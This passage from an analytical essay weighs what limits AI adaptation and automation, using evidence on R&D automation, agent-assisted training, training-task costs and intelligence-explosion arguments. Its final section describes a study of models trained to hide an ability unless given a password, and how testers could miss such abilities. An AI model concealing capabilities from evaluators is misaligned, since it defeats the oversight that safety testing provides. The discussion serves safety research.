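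The scale also has discrete levels, so if many kinds of task were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to that level within six months. The rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as good at research. The index also describes AI's role in the company's work and does not compare its performance with that of human researchers, as EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* notes. Claude could lead a task because it outperforms a person, or because its work is adequate and the person has something more important to do.

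Human ratings of a random sample of the tasks would help settle this, as would ratings by another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor these measurements.

### What staff surveys add

Surveying researchers is an alternative to model ratings, but it has worked poorly so far. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey in its argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. For example, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

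In a March poll of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title expresses doubt about that figure, calls for credible internal measurements instead. Even an accurate figure would not show which abilities the model lacks, because a researcher whose output quadrupled might still be making every important decision.

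METR later had much more access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Agents in a training run that nobody can repeat

PostTrainBench gives agents a task that takes little compute and has a clear score. *No Second Run* describes the opposite case. A new team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter model, 801-30B-A3B, from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months, with agents helping throughout. A full run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, so the team could do only one, after two shorter pilots. The team also had no single score to raise, because a base model is good if it improves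 a lot in later training.

The agents did best at finding faults. When given only the word "deepseek", a pilot model printed what looked like a secret access key and then copied one settings file over and over. In another sample, a pilot model was asked to recommend somewhere for dinner and went off topic into a made-up multiple-choice question. Agents wrote software to detect these patterns, searched all 1,053 parts of the training data, and traced each fault to the processing stage that had caused it. People decided which faults to investigate first and whether to approve each repair.

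Another fault could halve training speed when long documents made up only 10% of the mix. An agent traced the slowdown to chips that sat idle while others finished longer pieces of text. Regrouping the data made training 2.26 times as fast in a controlled comparison.

The team says that agents helped it resolve five difficult faults in about a month, and that diagnosing such faults can otherwise take months. That comparison is based on the team's experience, since nobody trained the model without agents. After one trillion training tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Data, settings and repairs all changed between the runs, so these gains cannot be credited to the agents alone.

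*No Second Run* argues that the bottleneck in such a project shifts from computing power to institutional memory, meaning knowledge of what the team has tried, what failed and why. The project had more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 settings, too many for one person to follow, so the team kept a shared record of measurements, changes and failed ideas that the agents could search. This information is purely local, because an agent could not have learned from any public document why a particular load-balancing setting had caused trouble three weeks earlier.

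### The same fine-tuning on different base models

After training its model, the team fine-tuned six base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following data. The first two score columns each average a different set of 13 tests. The last column averages five tests covering long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After, general tests | After, five special tests |
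|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 81.3 | 28.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 73.1 | 79.9 | 10.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 68.5 | 78.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 78.3 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 10.7 |

The models ranked in the same order on the general tests, which is good evidence that general capability limits the result when the training is equal. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between first and fifth place from 10.5 points to 5.5, although the change of tests may explain some of that. The team chose the fine-tuning data while developing its own model, 801, which may have helped that model, but 801 still did not beat Qwen3.5.

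The models ranked differently on the five special tests. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from third to last, and 801 led Qwen3.5 by eight points, mostly because of factual questions and long documents. The models received the same fine-tuning, which contained little that would teach facts, so 801 had probably learned them in pre-training. A company that needs those abilities would choose the wrong base model if it looked only at the general average.

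*No Second Run* also measured how fast models learn during fine-tuning. The team fitted a line to each model's scores:

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the amount of training so far, N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that first measurement, and k is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in training. On BFCL, the 801 model started at 31.3, behind Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.0, but it gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase while Qwen3 gained 3.3, and it finished ahead by 48.7 to 46.3. On the software faults in SWE-bench Pro, 801 started ahead and also improved faster, gaining 9.2 points per tenfold increase compared with 5.0 for Qwen3.

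Base models of the same size and design therefore learn at different speeds, which supports treating learning speed as part of what a base model contributes. But learning speed isn't purely general. The pre-training data for 801 included more than 100 billion tokens of agents solving real software problems, so the model had already trained on work close to SWE-bench Pro. This fits what *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found about early domain data.

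The team also compared its lightly tuned model with the makers' finished models. Across four tests of agent work, 801 averaged 58.4 and the next best, the coding model Flint, averaged 50.2. That lead comes from one test, which involves writing fast chip code. Without that test, Flint leads 53.2 to 52.0.

### What limits the agents

PostTrainBench gives the clearest evidence that an agent's ability affects how well it adapts a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5 in the same harness, with the same base model to train. Computing power and private knowledge cannot explain the difference, because both agents had the same computing power and the task did not require private knowledge. The result cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better in general or whether OpenAI had trained it on similar work.

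Judgement is harder to separate from ability because the two have improved together, and a model that knows more about training methods will usually also choose better ones. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on "well specified tasks" has roughly doubled in speed (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Progress may have been slower on tasks where somebody still has to decide the goal.

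Judgement matters more when each trial takes more computing power. If each idea has a 20% chance of working, the pass@k formula gives an agent that can run ten trials an 89% chance of at least one success. An agent with mediocre judgement can therefore compensate by trying more ideas on a small model, but not in a pre-training run, where even an experiment that isolates one cause takes weeks of chip time, according to *No Second Run*. Better judgement would reduce the computing power needed for each discovery, so judgement and computing power can partly substitute for each other. A high score on PostTrainBench is therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a large training project.

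The evidence is thinnest on how much a laboratory's own knowledge helps. The Shanghai team found its shared records essential, but it did not try the same diagnoses without them. A laboratory could measure the value of its records by asking an agent to predict which option worked in a few hundred past choices with known outcomes, once with the project's records up to the date of each choice and once without them. Repeating this with an older and a newer model would show whether general progress reduces the need for the records. The test would need almost no new training runs, but it would cover only ideas that somebody had thought worth trying.

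## What the answer implies for the pace of AI progress

Even if general models keep improving at the same speed, office work could change at very different rates depending on what limits adaptation. That limit also affects whether a pause in frontier development would delay automation and whether the largest AI companies could keep their lead.

### If specialisation is the limit

If specialisation is the limit, existing models could do much more office work once someone trained them for it. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made this claim on Patel's podcast in May 2025. Bricken expected models to automate white-collar work within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls", and even if people had to teach them every task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data. He didn't expect progress to stall,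 but thought collecting the data would be worthwhile anyway because it would cost little compared with white-collar salaries.

On this view, companies automate occupations one at a time, as it becomes profitable to pay for the data for each, so a pause in frontier development would hardly slow automation.

Patel objected in the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models could not learn on the job, so less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then. Greenblatt also doubted that automation would go very far without further progress. These forecasts are guesses that nobody can check, because progress did not stall.

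### The cost and supply of training tasks

Developers teach models office skills in training environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry in early 2026, found that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

Using the tasks costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost from 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

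64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480 per training run

With five runs, each task uses about $2,400 of computing. Mechanize sells training tasks and uses this figure to argue that developers should buy better ones, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

These prices allow a rough test of Douglas's economic argument. Suppose an occupation takes 10,000 training tasks at $2,000 each, plus the computing:

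10,000 × ($2,000 + $2,400) = $44 million

If 100,000 people do the job for $80,000 a year, their salaries come to $8 billion a year, and the training costs about 0.6% of that. Even ten times as many tasks would be affordable. But if five people do a job in a way specific to their company, they might earn $400,000 a year between them, while 100 training tasks would cost $440,000. Douglas's argument therefore works for skills that many employers need, while Patel's objection applies to the rest of each job. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much work is of each kind, or of how many training tasks an occupation requires.

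The supply of tasks is growing fast. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies selling environments and reports that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which often cost about $20,000 each. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the data company Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of general models. Barber and Denain found strong growth in environments for routine office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

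Money does not remove every obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are only so many top red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to hire. Both could be right, since accountants are much easier to find than leading security experts.

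The base model's capability also limits what it can learn from these tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2% to 3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Training on easier tasks can help the model start solving harder ones. Still, if base models stopped improving, buying more data would not necessarily automate the hardest parts of a job.

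If specialisation is the limit, the richest developers have an advantage, but competitors can often buy the same material. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones, according to Barber and Denain. A developer could also go into business itself to get data that nobody else can buy. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, says he thinks AI companies may do this one industry at a time. Patel doubts that learning from customers would give one company a runaway lead, because earlier advantages of this kind did little to reduce competition.

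### If general capability is the limit

If general capability is the limit, companies have to wait for better base models, and each new one improves AI's work in many fields at once. AI would get better at law, accounting and engineering at about the same time, even if nobody had bought training tasks for some of them. A pause in frontier development would delay automation in almost every field.

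Usage data offer some support. Anthropic analysed a million conversations with its chatbot and a million exchanges through its business service from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded less often on more complex work, and that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains. The models have improved a lot since then, so the success rates are out of date. Complex work also usually requires more information about the organisation, which could also explain the pattern.

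In this case the developers of the best base models would lead in every field at once, though perhaps not for long. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A company without access to the best model could therefore expect to have a model of similar general capability within a year, if the gap did not grow.

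### If local information is the limit

If local information is the limit, a better model helps an organisation little until someone finds and records what the model needs to know. Anthropic found some evidence for this in September 2025, when it studied how businesses used Claude through its API, which lets their software send requests directly to the model. For each kind of task, it compared the length of the input with the length of Claude's output, which it used as a rough measure of complexity. Each 1% increase in input length went with a 0.38% increase in output length. On average, output doubled only when the input was about six times as long:

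2^(1/0.38) ≈ 6.2

Businesses pay for every token they send, so they probably sent long inputs because Claude needed them. Anthropic concluded that access to information might limit complex uses more than Claude's abilities did. It gave the example of a sales strategy for an important customer, which depends partly on what account managers remember but have never written down.

The evidence is indirect. Input length explained only 29% of the variation in output length, and the data cover only tasks that businesses had managed to set up. Firms that gave up because their records were poor or because Claude made too many mistakes would be missing from the data, so we can't tell from them which reason was more common.

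If Anthropic's conclusion is right, adoption could lag far behind capability. Software teams would automate early because they keep their code in one searchable place, while sales teams would take longer. The largest AI companies would gain less from having the best model, because a slightly weaker one with access to the right files might do the job better. Reed thinks organisations that hold such data have much more bargaining power than they realise.

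Patel argues that blaming slow adoption is a poor excuse for models' lack of ability. He cites Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy quickly, and adds that a model with human abilities would fit in even more easily, since it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. But new employees also learn by asking questions and noticing when colleagues object to their decisions. A model that did this well would collect much of the local information it lacked, so this information may be a bottleneck partly because current models are bad at gathering it.

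### What adoption figures can show

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI at their organisations. Of the respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That was about the same share as a year earlier, although the share whose organisations were scaling AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%. In the 2026 survey, 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity.

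Any of the three limits would produce this combination. If general capability is too low, models help with parts of a job, but employees still have to check and finish the work. If models lack specialised training, firms benefit mainly on the easier tasks. If models lack local information, employees can supply it with each request, which speeds up their own work but does not let the firm reorganise a whole process around the model.

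The toy model shows why the survey cannot separate these explanations. Success is the product of g, s and c, so it cannot exceed the lowest of the three. If a firm can remove human checking only when success reaches 90%, any one factor below 0.9 prevents this, and the profit figures would look the same whichever factor it was.

Profits may also have stayed flat for reasons unrelated to adaptation. About 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, in which case AI raises productivity without raising profit.

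The 37% is a share of respondents, not a representative share of firms. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly, whereas Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026 put the share of US businesses using AI at about a quarter. The two surveys use different questions, but a gap that large suggests that McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that are unusually likely to adopt AI. The profit question also counts tiny and large effects alike, but the share reporting a large effect, defined as at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value, was also unchanged, at about 6%.

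Nearly three quarters of these high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents, and they were more likely to have organised scattered company data into a linked structure. This hints that local information and organisation limit how much firms gain from AI. But there were only 92 high performers, and firms that already profit from AI have more reason to reorganise their work and data.

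### How better models make adaptation cheaper

A better general model can also reduce the cost of specialisation, so over several years the two are hard to separate. This creates a feedback loop:

1. A better model writes training tasks, builds graders and runs more of the training.
2. Adaptation becomes worthwhile for more kinds of work.
3. Some of the adapted models help with AI research, for example by cleaning data or speeding up code.
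4. That research produces a better general model, and the loop begins again.

Parts of this loop already exist. Agents on PostTrainBench adapt small models without human help, and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

The savings depend on which costs remain. In the example above, each training task cost $2,000 to create and $2,400 in computing. If AI created the tasks for free, the total would fall 45%, from $4,400 to $2,400. The 100 tasks for the five-person job would then cost $240,000, less than the five people's combined salaries for a year, so adaptation would begin to look worthwhile. But better models may also attempt longer tasks, which use more computing.

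Savings may be larger across whole projects, since the final training run was only a tiny part of Thomson's cost. Agents that could do most of the other work might make such projects affordable for smaller companies.

A stronger base model also makes RL workable on more tasks, because it succeeds at them often enough to learn. The loop helps less with local information, because someone at the firm still has to decide what counts as good work there and give the model access to the firm's records.

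### Whether data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion

If the loop ran fast enough, it could produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow this process but not prevent it. The essay considers an explosion driven by better software, inside data centres whose chip supply grows only slowly.

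Forethought does not think such an explosion would need ever larger amounts of data, because the forecasts already assume that software gets the same ability from less data and computing. It takes two other problems more seriously, the first of which is data quality. Developers now improve their data by paying experts or copying what people have built, but an AI system that surpassed the best experts would have to create better examples itself. This is harder but should still be possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

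The second problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", is that models might understand methods invented by AI less well than methods invented by people. Models understand the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from millions of explanations and programs that people wrote. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist.

Forethought argues that these problems would slow each advance by a similar proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before.

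This result depends on the delay staying proportional. If the three advances took 2, 4 and 8 times as long instead, each would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects the delay to stay proportional because people have written nothing about a new method when it first appears. This is plausible, but no one has measured it. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

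Forethought expects AI to learn most other jobs quickly after an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers would by then have designed a learning method at least as sample-efficient as people. It accepts that trained networks transfer poorly to new fields, but argues that learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go with the same algorithm. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from. Firms might refuse to share their data, but they could agree to have a model trained on it for their use alone. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

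The essay makes two large exceptions. Data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and therefore the start of the explosion. Some algorithmic improvements work only with more computing power, which Forethought says could very plausibly block the explosion altogether. It counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

Four months earlier, Reed had made the objection that is hardest to answer. Better sample efficiency helps a model learn more from existing data, but for many tasks the relevant data do not exist. For instance, people have written a great deal about running companies but have left few records of individual decisions and their results. Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some information appears only after deployment, such as whether customers want a new product, so a system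 inside a data centre cannot simulate it reliably.

The same difficulty affects the search for a better learning method. Researchers need realistic problems to tell whether one method is better than another, and Reed thinks an isolated system would improve its test scores instead of its learning method. He cites the gap between coding benchmarks and maintainers' decisions. Transformer also mentions self-driving cars, which have taken decades partly because developers cannot safely make millions of mistakes on real roads.

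Forethought replies that a system could test its learning methods on very different digital tasks, then check them on a few real ones. This is a fairly good answer to Reed for existing office jobs, where people already do the work and could record it. It is weaker for a new drone design, because recordings of today's engineers would not show how the design performs in a war. According to Transformer, Reed expects difficulties in collecting and using data to add several years. For office work, much of the disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to collect enough real experience.

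### Two consequences for safety testing

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but someone may adapt a model after it is tested. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, trained language models to hide an ability unless they received a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and giving a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well. A tester who uses only prompts could therefore miss an ability that someone else would find by training the model.

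These models already had the hidden ability, so the experiment does not show how much new ability training can add. Moonshot's experiment with hacking data comes closer to measuring that, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was good at hacking even without that data.

METR (2024) proposed adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements. The right size for the margin depends on what limits adaptation. If general capability is the limit, a small margin might be enough, because training would add little. If specialisation is the limit, testers should fine-tune the model on the dangerous task themselves. The hardest case is when local information is the limit, because testers cannot find out what a model would do with a laboratory's unpublished methods unless they have those methods.

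Even a thorough test can go out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that better training methods or harnesses could make an openly released model much more dangerous over time. It recommends that developers forecast such improvements and repeat their tests as methods improve.

Repeating the tests helps most when the developer can still act on the results. A developer can restrict access to a closed model but cannot recall open weights that people have downloaded. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace. Adapting these models is also cheap compared with building them, as Thomson's final training run showed, so someone with the right data could try to restore an ability that the developer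 had removed. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to fine-tune them on dangerous tasks before release, because if a later test reveals a problem, they can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.
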